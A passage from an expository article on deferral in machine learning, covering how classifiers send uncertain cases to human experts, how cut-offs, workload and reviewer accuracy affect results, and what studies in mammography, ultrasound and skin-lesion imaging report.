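| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups raises the requirement because the accepted risk of a false guarantee has to cover all of them. The gap between the error rate and the limit matters far more, since a 9% error rate is very hard to distinguish from a limit of 10%. For rare classes, it may be more realistic to defer every case.

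### When the incoming cases change

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 images a day and its experts can review 200. On normal days, 200 images score below the fixed cut-off. Then the clinic replaces its camera. The new images look slightly different from the training images, and 450 a day score below the cut-off.

| | Deferred per day | Images below the cut-off left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, either method | 200 | 0 |
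| After the change, frozen cut-off | 450 | 0 |
| After the change, fixed 20% | 200 | 250 |

With the frozen cut-off, the experts fall behind by 250 images a day, and after five days 1,250 patients are waiting. If a fixed 20% of images is deferred instead, the experts notice nothing unusual, but the model decides 250 images a day that it would previously have deferred. If it is right on 75% of them, it makes about 62 mistakes a day, whereas experts with 95% accuracy would have made about 12.

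Cut-offs based on cost or target accuracy are also fixed, so they produce the same surge. They may also no longer be justified, because a score of 0.7 can correspond to a different accuracy after the change.

In a simulation with six groups of cases, Zhou and Wang set cut-offs using three groups and applied them to the other three. With methods meant to guarantee at most a 10% chance of exceeding the target error rate, the error rate exceeded the target in 9% to 30% of trials. When all six groups appeared in both the data used to set the cut-offs and the data they were applied to, it exceeded the target in at most 1% of trials.

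Priye and colleagues tested a classifier that identifies what users want from a digital assistant. When 30% of the requests fell outside its list of classes, retained accuracy with the old cut-off dropped to 75%, below the 90% target. Correcting for the new mix of requests raised retained accuracy to 94%, but coverage fell to 46%.

Deferring a fixed percentage of cases can help little when the change is severe. Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Sending half of the days to reviewers with 95% accuracy lowered the average daily cost only from 1.87 to 1.77. The scores no longer identified the days when a review would help most.

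It is safer to keep the frozen cut-off, set a daily limit on reviews and decide in advance what happens to cases above the limit. A clinic might hold them until the next day, call in more experts or stop making automatic decisions until someone has found out why deferrals rose. Leaving the extra cases to the model makes sense only if a delay would do more harm than the likely mistakes. This arrangement relies on confidence scores falling when the cases change, because otherwise the number of deferrals won't reveal the change.

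### When reviewers fall behind

Queues can also build up on ordinary days, and waiting has a cost of its own. The cost rule can include it. If sending one more case to the experts adds waiting costs of w, for that case and those behind it, the line becomes

$$p < h - \frac{r + w}{e}$$

With the earlier figures, a waiting cost of $10 lowers the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80. The model then keeps some cases that it would defer if there were no waiting cost.

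Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best cut-off for each queue length, assuming that the experts are always right. In their experiments, a mistake costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. One case arrives every round, and the experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. Waiting costs lower the cut-off from 0.75 to at most 0.69, even when the queue is empty, and it falls further as the queue grows.

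Their system also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, using only the deferred cases. If the model happens to be right on the first few cases at some level, the system may start accepting every answer at that level. It then receives no more labels there that could correct an overestimate. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use a cautious estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as evidence accumulates, so the system defers more cases at first and fewer later.

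They tested this with two language models on two sets of mathematics problems and on the medical exam questions of MedMCQA. The confidence score was the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed. On MedMCQA, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. The excess cost over an ideal policy there was 20 to 65 times higher for a system that treated agreement as the chance of being right than for the best version of their method. The gap was much smaller on the mathematics problems, where agreement predicted correctness better.

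A team that sets its cut-off from past reviews has the same gap in its labels. If experts have only seen cases below the old cut-off, their records can't show how accurate the model is above it. The labelled sample needs to include cases from above the cut-off too.

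## What the human reviewers add

Deferral improves decisions only if the experts are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. Retained accuracy covers only the cases the model keeps, so it can't show whether deferral helped.

### When deferral raises accuracy

If the model decided every case alone, its accuracy would be

model-alone accuracy = coverage × retained accuracy + deferral rate × model's accuracy on the deferred cases

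System accuracy has the same first term, but its second term uses the experts' accuracy on the deferred cases. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from deferral:

gain = deferral rate × (experts' accuracy on the deferred cases − model's accuracy on the deferred cases)

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. It defers the 200 least certain cases, which contain 60 of the errors. The 800 cases it keeps contain the other 40, so its accuracy on them is 95%. On the deferred cases, the model alone would have been 70% accurate.

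| Experts' accuracy on the deferred cases | Experts' errors | Errors in all 1,000 cases | System accuracy | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 50 | 95% | +5 points |
| 75% | 50 | 90 | 91% | +1 point |
| 70% | 60 | 100 | 90% | 0 |
| 65% | 70 | 110 | 89% | −1 point |

Retained accuracy is 95% in every row. The model is right on 70% of the cases it defers, so experts must be more than 70% accurate on those cases to improve overall accuracy. A better confidence score lowers this threshold by deferring more of the model's errors. If the 200 deferred cases had contained 90 of the errors, the model would have been right on only 55% of them, and experts with 65% accuracy would have helped.

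*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula and applies it to data sets that include human labels. The table gives results for the most accurate of seven deferral methods on each task. The last column follows from the formula.

| Task | Deferral rate | People's lead over the model on deferred cases | Gain in system accuracy |
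|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | 10% | 29.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Photographs in ten classes | 10% | 26.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Shapes of galaxies | 10% | 9.6 points | 1.0 point |

The gain for galaxies could have been due to chance. When the system deferred more than 30% of the galaxies, people were less accurate than the model on the deferred ones, so deferral lowered accuracy. For tweets and galaxies, the "correct" label was a majority vote of human annotators, which probably favours people in this comparison.

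The formula needs the model's answers on the deferred cases, so the system should store them even though nobody acts on them. If those answers are missing, Palomba and colleagues suggest comparing the model's accuracy just above the cut-off with the experts' accuracy just below it. If the model is right on 80% of the cases just above and the experts on 90% of those just below, the experts are about 10 points better at that level of confidence, and a higher cut-off would raise accuracy. On the real data sets, there were often too few cases near the cut-off to give a clear result.

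### Comparisons for a fair test

A test of deferral should compare the system with the model alone, the experts alone, and random deferral at the same rate. The next table continues the example, assuming the experts would be right on 97% of the 800 cases the model keeps.

| Experts' accuracy on the uncertain cases | Model alone | Deferral by confidence | Random deferral of 20% | Experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
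| 95% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 96.6% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| 65% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 90.1% | 90.6% |

The experts alone are the most accurate in every row, but they have to review 1,000 cases instead of 200. If a hospital's doctors already read every scan, introducing this system would save time but lead to more errors, which a comparison with only the model would not show.

Comparing deferral by confidence with random deferral shows whether the confidence score adds anything beyond the extra human work. In the last row, deferring random cases works better than deferring the uncertain ones, because the experts are worse than the model on the uncertain cases but slightly better on average. Deferral by confidence beats random deferral only when the experts' lead over the model is larger on the uncertain cases than across all cases.

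These comparisons also require experts to review a random sample of the cases the model would keep, preferably without knowing which cases those are. The correct answers should come from another source, such as a biopsy, because reviewers judged against their own answers would always be marked correct.

Results may also need to be reported by group. In Palomba and colleagues' chest X-ray test, people were 26 percentage points more accurate than the model on the deferred images of men. For women, the lead was smaller and could have been due to chance. In Mozannar and Sontag's simulation with tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. The simulated expert was equally accurate for both groups and had a gap of only 3 points, but when a confidence-based rule divided the tweets between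 the classifier and the expert, the gap grew to 45 points.

### Whether people find the same cases hard

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested people on the cases a model had deferred. The task was to say whether a photograph from a wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, which were about 1% of the total.

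The researchers selected 80 deferred photographs, half of which the model had classified correctly, and gave them to 198 online participants. Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The second figure is no better than guessing; distant or camouflaged animals are hard for people to see too.

Allowing for the model's actual accuracy on the deferred photographs, these figures imply that people would be right on about 60% of them all, only about 2 percentage points more than the model. Deferring 1% of photographs would therefore raise system accuracy by about 0.02 points. An estimate based on earlier labels from volunteers had shown a substantial improvement. The participants were different people and had only brief training, so differences in skill may explain part of the shortfall.

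Human reviewers are more likely to help when they know something the model doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with professional radiologists. Showing them an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. For deferred cases, a fuller patient history may therefore help more than a second look at the same image.

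### What reviewers see and are told

Bondi and colleagues also varied whether the message beside each photograph gave the model's answer, the fact that the model had deferred, both or neither. The table shows the participants' accuracy. The two figures in the bottom row are approximate because they are calculated from published averages.

| | No mention of deferral | Told that the model deferred |
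|---|---|---|
| Model's answer hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Model's answer shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they were told that the model had deferred but weren't told its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, though they didn't test this explanation.

Showing people the model's answer without mentioning deferral raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Even without seeing its answers, people agreed with the model less often on the photographs it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues think this left its wrong answers more room to change people's minds. On these figures, showing the answer helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. In the experiment it was right on 50%. It had been right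 on nine of the ten practice examples, which may have led participants to trust it too much.

Whether reviewers should see the model's answer can depend on the task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy for fact-checking was to automate the confident cases and show people the AI's prediction on the rest. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases between the AI and people. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Hiding the model's answer is therefore a reasonable default when its accuracy on deferred cases is low or unknown.

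#### When a model defers on part of a case

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 259 clinicians treating patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none. An AI system scored each condition separately, so it could defer on one while predicting another.

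Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system withheld all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the system withheld its prediction or would have withheld it.

| | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
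|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI predictions shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferring prevented the rise in unneeded treatments but not the rise in missed ones. Accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, a difference that could have been due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. The predictions for the other conditions may also have distracted them. However, the cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could explain part of the change.

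Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests training could help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and only 11% of the withheld predictions were right. Clinicians with 55% accuracy are far above the 11% needed to break even, but no real confidence score identifies errors this well. The study therefore shows how clinicians react to deferral but doesn't measure how much a working system would gain from it.

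#### Combining the two answers afterwards

A system can also use the model's probabilities without showing them to the reviewer. In *Take Expert Advice Judiciously*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues combine the probabilities with the expert's answer using Bayes' rule. For each class, the system multiplies the model's probability by the chance that the expert would give this answer if that class were the true one. It then divides each result by the total of all the results.

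Suppose the model gives melanoma 50%, common mole 40% and benign keratosis 10%, and a dermatologist who hasn't seen these figures answers "common mole". If the dermatologist is right 80% of the time and splits the errors evenly between the other two classes, multiplying each of the model's probabilities by the chance of that answer for that class gives 0.05, 0.32 and 0.01. The combined probability of a common mole is 0.32 / 0.38, or 84%. If the model had given melanoma 85%, common mole 10% and benign keratosis 5%, and the dermatologist were right only 60% of the time, melanoma would remain the most probable answer at 71%.

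This protects the system from weak reviewers, because their answers count for less. Gupta and colleagues report that the combined accuracy was always higher than the model's, however accurate the expert was. But the calculation assumes that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the model's once the true class is known. This assumption fails for Bondi and colleagues' photographs, so the combined probability would be too high when the expert and the model make the same mistake.

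### How the mix of cases affects reviewers

Deferral changes the mix of cases that experts see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the system deferred the 10% of test images whose top predicted probability was lowest, it deferred 48% of the test images in the rarer class. That class therefore made up a much larger share of the experts' queue than of the incoming images.

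Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined how such a change affects radiologists. They selected 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, where nearly all women are healthy, so that half came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Radiologists read them without knowing the proportion, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI system's scores and markings. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

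| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on the 758 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% | 80% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 74% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 80% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82% |

The study radiologists found many more cancers than the original readers but raised many more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think these radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. The study can't isolate this effect because its radiologists weren't the original readers, lacked the patient histories those readers had, and knew their decisions wouldn't affect any patient.

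With AI, the radiologists moved towards the AI's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The AI's cut-off came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found. Their accuracy still rose from 74% to 80% because they raised far fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, so a test of reviewers should report both kinds of error.

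Pesenti and colleagues found a different reaction in a controlled experiment. They asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. All the images came from the same pool of deferred cases, but the proportions differed between groups.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images shown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
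| 90% | 62% | 65% |

Participants did worse on whichever class was more common. Because most of the images belonged to that class, overall accuracy fell by 9 or 10 percentage points. Based on visual search research, we would have expected the opposite, since airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare items.

The participants may have expected a more even mix. After a long run of "smooth" answers, a person may start to doubt them and choose "not smooth" for variety. In the uneven groups, switches after longer runs were more often wrong, but the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis. They suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. The participants were not experts and received no feedback, so professionals might react differently.

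The mammography study and the galaxy experiment had opposite results, so it is hard to predict how a new mix of cases will affect the experts' accuracy. Their accuracy before the system was introduced is therefore only a rough guide, and it needs to be measured again on the deferred cases under working conditions.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes account of where the experts are reliable as well as where the model is unsure. If all errors are equally serious and reviews are free, it should defer a case whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

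Mozannar and Sontag's method adds one output, "defer", to the classifier's list of classes. Each training example has a correct label and a record of the expert's answer. The training loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{correct class}} - \begin{cases}\log p_{\text{defer}} & \text{if the expert was right}\\ 0 & \text{if the expert was wrong}\end{cases}$$

The first term of the loss rewards probability on the correct class, and the second rewards probability on "defer" when the expert was right. The outputs must sum to 1, so the two terms trade off against each other. Over many similar cases, the average loss is lowest when each class's output is proportional to its true probability and the "defer" output is proportional to the expert's accuracy.

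For example, suppose a certain kind of lesion is melanoma 60% of the time and a common mole 40% of the time. If the expert is right on 80% of these lesions, the three quantities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing by their total, 1.8, gives outputs of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. "Defer" is the highest, so the case goes to the expert. If the expert is right on only 50%, the outputs are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the classifier predicts melanoma. The entropy would be the same in both situations because the class probabilities are the same.

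In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag tested learning to defer on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert, who was right 94% of the time on some of the 100 classes and guessed at random on the others. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 classes, system accuracy was on average 1.6 points higher than with a confidence-based method. That method also used records of the expert's answers, to estimate the expert's confidence separately and compare it with the classifier's, so the 1.6 points don't measure the advantage over entropy. The simulated expert's clear-cut strengths also suit learning to defer unusually well.

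One experiment used real people's labels for small photographs in ten classes. Learning to defer reached a system accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the confidence-based method and 95.2% for the people alone. But it deferred 48% of the photographs, while the confidence-based method deferred 21%. A comparison at the same deferral rate would have been fairer.

#### Adding deferral to an existing classifier

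Many organisations can't retrain their classifier. Soen and colleagues' 2026 method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small extra network to decide which cases to defer. On each training example, the classifier and the expert each receive a weight, which is higher when their loss is lower. In a simple version, the weight is 1 for a right answer and 0.135 for a wrong one. The extra network learns to estimate the ratio of the classifier's average weight to the expert's for similar cases, and the system defers the cases with the lowest ratios.

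Here are three invented types of photograph.

| Type of photograph | Model's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Model's average weight | Expert's average weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale lesions | 60% | 90% | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Lesions on scarred skin | 80% | 99% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Blurred photographs | 60% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Ranking cases by a well-calibrated top probability would give the blurred photographs the same priority for deferral as the pale lesions, although the expert reads the blurred photographs no better than the model does. Ranking by the ratio puts the blurred photographs last. Once the additional network is trained, changing the deferral rate requires only a new cut-off.

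Soen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 and on medical images. With clean training data, it performed about as well as deferring by top probability. It did better than top probability when the training data had wrong labels or few examples of some classes, and when the expert was a specialist in certain classes. On one set of skin images with a specialist expert, top probability did very badly. However, the "expert" was another neural network, usually a larger one, so these results don't show how well the method predicts people's strengths and weaknesses.

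Unlike deferral based on entropy, learning to defer needs records of expert decisions on cases with known answers. In their ten-class test, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 photographs and trained a separate model to predict where people would err on the rest. Like the labelled cases used to set a cut-off, the records have to include some cases that the model would not defer. They can go out of date when the reviewers change or start to see different information.

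A team without enough records can start with entropy or top probability, store both the model's and the expert's answer on every deferred case, and compare their accuracy for each predicted class. If the experts are less accurate than the model on one predicted class, the system can stop deferring cases in that class.

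## Results in medical imaging

The best test so far of entropy-based deferral in medicine comes from breast screening in the Netherlands. In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), Verboom, Kroes and colleagues applied an AI model to past examinations and calculated that it could have decided 38% of them alone, with almost no change in the number of cancers found. They could calculate this because the records included the radiologists' decisions on every examination. Most other imaging studies have no expert decisions on the deferred cases, so they show how accurate a classifier is on the cases it keeps, but not whether deferral would leave patients better off.

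### Mammograms that the model reads alone

In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Verboom and colleagues studied 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, carried out in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Screening found 332 cancers in these women, and another 34 were found between screening rounds.

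The strategy has four steps:

1. The model finds suspicious regions in the mammogram, scores each one for malignancy and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination.
2. It computes how uncertain the scoring is.
3. If the uncertainty is above a cut-off, two radiologists read the examination as usual.
4. Otherwise, the model decides alone. It recalls the woman if the malignancy score is above a second cut-off and clears her if it is below.

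The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, explains that some used the variation between dropout runs and others used the malignancy probability itself, for either the most suspicious region or all regions. The researchers set both cut-offs on half of the data and tested them on the other half, keeping each woman's examinations in the same half. They looked for the cut-offs that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did.

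Three of the eight measures allowed a useful split. The best was the entropy of the mean malignancy score for the most suspicious region. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Strategy | Examinations read by radiologists | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Model decides when its entropy is low | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
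| Model clears the lowest malignancy scores, radiologists read the rest | 91.1% | Similar to double reading | Similar to double reading |
| Model decides everything | 0% | 52.8 | Similar to double reading |

The differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but with only about 166 screen-detected cancers in the test half, a small drop in detection would be hard to see. The model alone would have recalled more than twice as many women to find a similar number of cancers.

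The comparison in the third row, which makes entropy look very useful, is not quite equal because the entropy strategy lets the model recall women as well as clear them. The model can therefore make up for a cancer it misses by finding one that the radiologists overlooked, which a model that only clears women can't do.

#### The cancer it would have missed

Under the entropy strategy, the model would have wrongly cleared one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found. She was 52, and her cancer was visible as small calcifications. It was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The radiologists also found the case difficult. The first saw nothing abnormal, the second was suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration.

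The model gave one woman with cancer a malignancy score of 30, which was too low for a recall, and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. Two other women with cancer also scored too low for a recall, at 40 and 44, but their examinations went to the radiologists because their uncertainties were higher, at 0.86 and 0.98.

These values imply a cut-off between 0.57 and 0.86. On a scale where 1 means a 50/50 split, an uncertainty of at least 0.57 corresponds to a predicted malignancy probability between about 13% and 87%. Nearly two-thirds of the examinations were above the cut-off, yet fewer than 1% of all examinations involved a cancer. The model's scores are therefore far too high to be read as the chance of cancer. The strategy still worked because the researchers set both cut-offs from recorded outcomes. A hospital that chose an entropy cut-off from the formula alone would have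 had no protection against the inflated scores.

#### What a replay of old readings can show

The decision has only two classes, recall or no recall. With two classes, entropy and top probability rank cases in the same order when both are computed from the same probabilities. The study therefore supports deferring by uncertainty, but it gives no reason to prefer entropy to top probability, which is simpler.

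The study's great strength is that it used radiologists' real decisions on the deferred examinations. The low-entropy examinations were easier for the model, which had a 0.96 chance of scoring an examination with cancer higher than one without, compared with 0.87 on the uncertain examinations. At the radiologists' specificity, the model found 85.4% of the cancers in the low-entropy group and double reading found 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the uncertain group, the radiologists found more cancers than the model, which makes deferring those examinations worthwhile.

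However, the radiologists made those decisions while reading the full mix of examinations, and they might behave differently if they saw only the uncertain ones. A change in how often they saw cancer could affect their decisions, but that change would have been small, because cancer was about as common among the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). Their work would still have become harder, because women with dense breasts, whose mammograms are difficult to read, were more likely to be in the uncertain group.

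For the same reason, reading 38% fewer examinations may save less than 38% of the time. Verboom and colleagues didn't measure reading time. Their data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The uncertainty score covered only the classification of suspicious regions, so a cancer that the model failed to mark as a region would not have raised the score.

The workload figure also depends on double reading. In an interview with AJMC (2025), a managed care journal, Verboom expected the numbers to differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. The method might still help there.

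Verboom told RSNA that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, but under this strategy the model alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom suggests that radiologists could check those too. This would add little work, since 19% of 23.7 recalls per 1,000 is fewer than five examinations per 1,000. Also checking the women whom the model clears would remove nearly all of the reduction in radiologists' workload.

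#### Earlier studies

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig et al., 2017) tested referral by uncertainty for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Leibig and colleagues ran a network with dropout repeatedly on each photograph and referred the photographs on which its answers varied most. Referring up to 20% was enough to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the rest, the levels recommended in Britain. No doctor read the referred photographs.

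Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) used doctors' recorded decisions to build CoDoC, a system closer to learning to defer than to deferral by entropy. CoDoC learns from past cases which of the AI's scores are those where clinicians are more accurate than the AI, and defers only cases with those scores. On British mammography records, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

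### Triage by cancer risk is a different method

Several large trials have used AI to reduce the reading of mammograms, but they sorted the examinations by cancer risk rather than uncertainty. The two methods give similar results for most healthy women but differ on the most suspicious cases.

| Malignancy probability | Triage by risk | Deferral by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | AI clears the woman | AI clears the woman |
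| 50% | Radiologists read | Radiologists read |
| 98% | Radiologists read | AI recalls the woman |

The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists triage as one of three ways to add AI to double reading. The others are to replace one of the two readers with AI, or to show the AI's markings to both readers.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a prospective study, which follows patients as they are screened instead of using old records. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and the AI excluded the rest as low-risk. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by almost exactly the same percentage. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Blackstone (2026), in the physician-written newsletter *AI Reads First*,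 reports that the trial found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and no increase in false alarms.

These trials show that AI can safely take over some of the reading in a working screening programme, but not that its uncertainty is a good guide to which examinations it should read. Risk triage that removes the two-thirds of examinations with the lowest risk can make cancer up to three times as common in the third left for radiologists. In the Dutch study, deferral by uncertainty barely changed how common cancer was in the examinations radiologists read.

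No prospective trial of deferral by uncertainty seems to have been published by December 2026. Verboom called for one in 2025.

#### Telling radiologists when to rely on the AI

The closest recent work with human readers uses a system's uncertainty to advise them. Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented it at the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026, and *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes the results. The system labels its prediction for each mammogram as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain, and radiologists should rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones.

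| | Cancers found | Negative readings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With ordinary AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI and the three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The article's summary gives 93% instead of 95% for the last row. Specificity did not differ significantly between the methods, so finding the extra cancers apparently didn't lead to many more false alarms.

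The gain is very large, but the test set was very different from ordinary screening. Without AI, a third of the negative readings were wrong, whereas in the Dutch data about one negative reading in 1,000 was followed by a cancer before the next round. The test set must therefore have contained a very high proportion of cancers, and perhaps unusually difficult ones. Bahl said that the results need larger reader studies and validation in more varied populations. The report also doesn't name the uncertainty score, so the result can't be attributed to entropy.

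### How many mistakes the uncertain cases contain

A decision with several possible diagnoses is a better test of entropy than a choice between recall and no recall, because entropy and top probability can rank cases differently when there are more than two classes. In *Early-fusion hybrid CNN-transformer models for multiclass ovarian tumor ultrasound classification*, Garcia-Atutxa, Martínez-Más and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort 1,469 ultrasound images from a hospital in Beijing into eight classes: seven types of cyst or tumour, and normal ovary. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed the diagnoses. The network correctly classified 92.1% of images not used in training.

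The researchers then ranked the images by entropy and divided them into tenths.

| Tenth, from most to least certain | Error rate |
|---|---|
| First to fifth | Close to 0% |
| Seventh | About 2% |
| Ninth | About 8% |
| Tenth | About 43% |

The most uncertain tenth of the images, about 147, contains about 63 mistakes. The network is right on only 57% of these images, so experts would need to do better than that for deferral to help. Choosing among eight classes is hard, but a specialist should easily exceed 57%. Accuracy on the images the network keeps would rise to between 96% and 98%. This is a range because the published error rates for each tenth add up to slightly fewer mistakes than the overall accuracy implies.

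Deferring the ninth tenth of the ranking as well would be much harder to justify. Experts would review another 147 images to catch about 12 mistakes, and they would have to be more than 92% accurate to remove more mistakes than they added. Because the error rate rises steeply at the end of the ranking, 10% is a natural deferral rate for this network.

No expert read the deferred images, and Garcia-Atutxa and colleagues didn't compare entropy with top probability. The network's 92% accuracy is also a reason for caution. It is surprisingly high for a combination of two existing networks that were right on 75% and 72% of the images separately, and nobody has yet checked it on images from another hospital.

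A smaller study of diabetic retinopathy had a similar result. In *MultiRetNet*, Islam, Deo and colleagues (2026) used a network to grade 85 eyes as having no retinopathy, an earlier form or an advanced form. The average entropy was 0.456 for the 70 eyes graded correctly and 0.686 for the 15 graded wrongly. If these figures use natural logarithms, as seems likely, the normalised values are about 0.42 and 0.62. The published test statistic implies an AUROC of 0.76, meaning that a wrongly graded eye had higher entropy than a correctly graded one about three times out of four. This is a rough estimate because it is based on only 15 mistakes. Islam and colleagues suggest sending low-confidence eyes to a clinician but did not test any deferral rate.

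#### Skin lesions and a different kind of uncertainty

Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, report one of the clearest gains from deferral. Their network uses a photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site to predict whether a lesion needs a biopsy. They tested it on 10,010 records from a public archive. The first two columns of the table give their results, and the other columns are derived from these.

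| Deferral rate | Retained accuracy | Mistakes the network keeps | Mistakes it defers | Network's accuracy on the deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 761 | 0 | |
| 10% | 95.1% | about 440 | about 320 | 68% |
| 20% | 98.2% | about 145 | about 615 | 69% |

Deferring 20% of the lesions to experts removes four-fifths of the mistakes the network would otherwise make. The second 10% deferred contains nearly as many mistakes as the first, so going from 10% to 20% looks worthwhile here, unlike in the ovarian study.

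Dermatologists would need to be right on more than about 69% of the deferred lesions to raise overall accuracy. If they were right on 90%, system accuracy at 20% deferral would be 96.6%, not 98.2%. Mahin and Li call this part of their work a triage simulation, and it includes no decisions by dermatologists. Even with such decisions, a fair comparison would be difficult because the archive's labels for harmless lesions mostly come from expert consensus, and dermatologists tend to agree with each other.

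The study also doesn't use entropy. Its network produces an amount of evidence for each class, and the uncertainty depends on the total:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{\text{evidence for biopsy} + \text{evidence against biopsy} + 2}$$

The network calculates the probability of each class by adding 1 to the evidence for that class, then dividing by the sum of these values across all classes.

| Evidence for biopsy | Evidence against | Probability that biopsy is needed | Evidential uncertainty | Normalised entropy |
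|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

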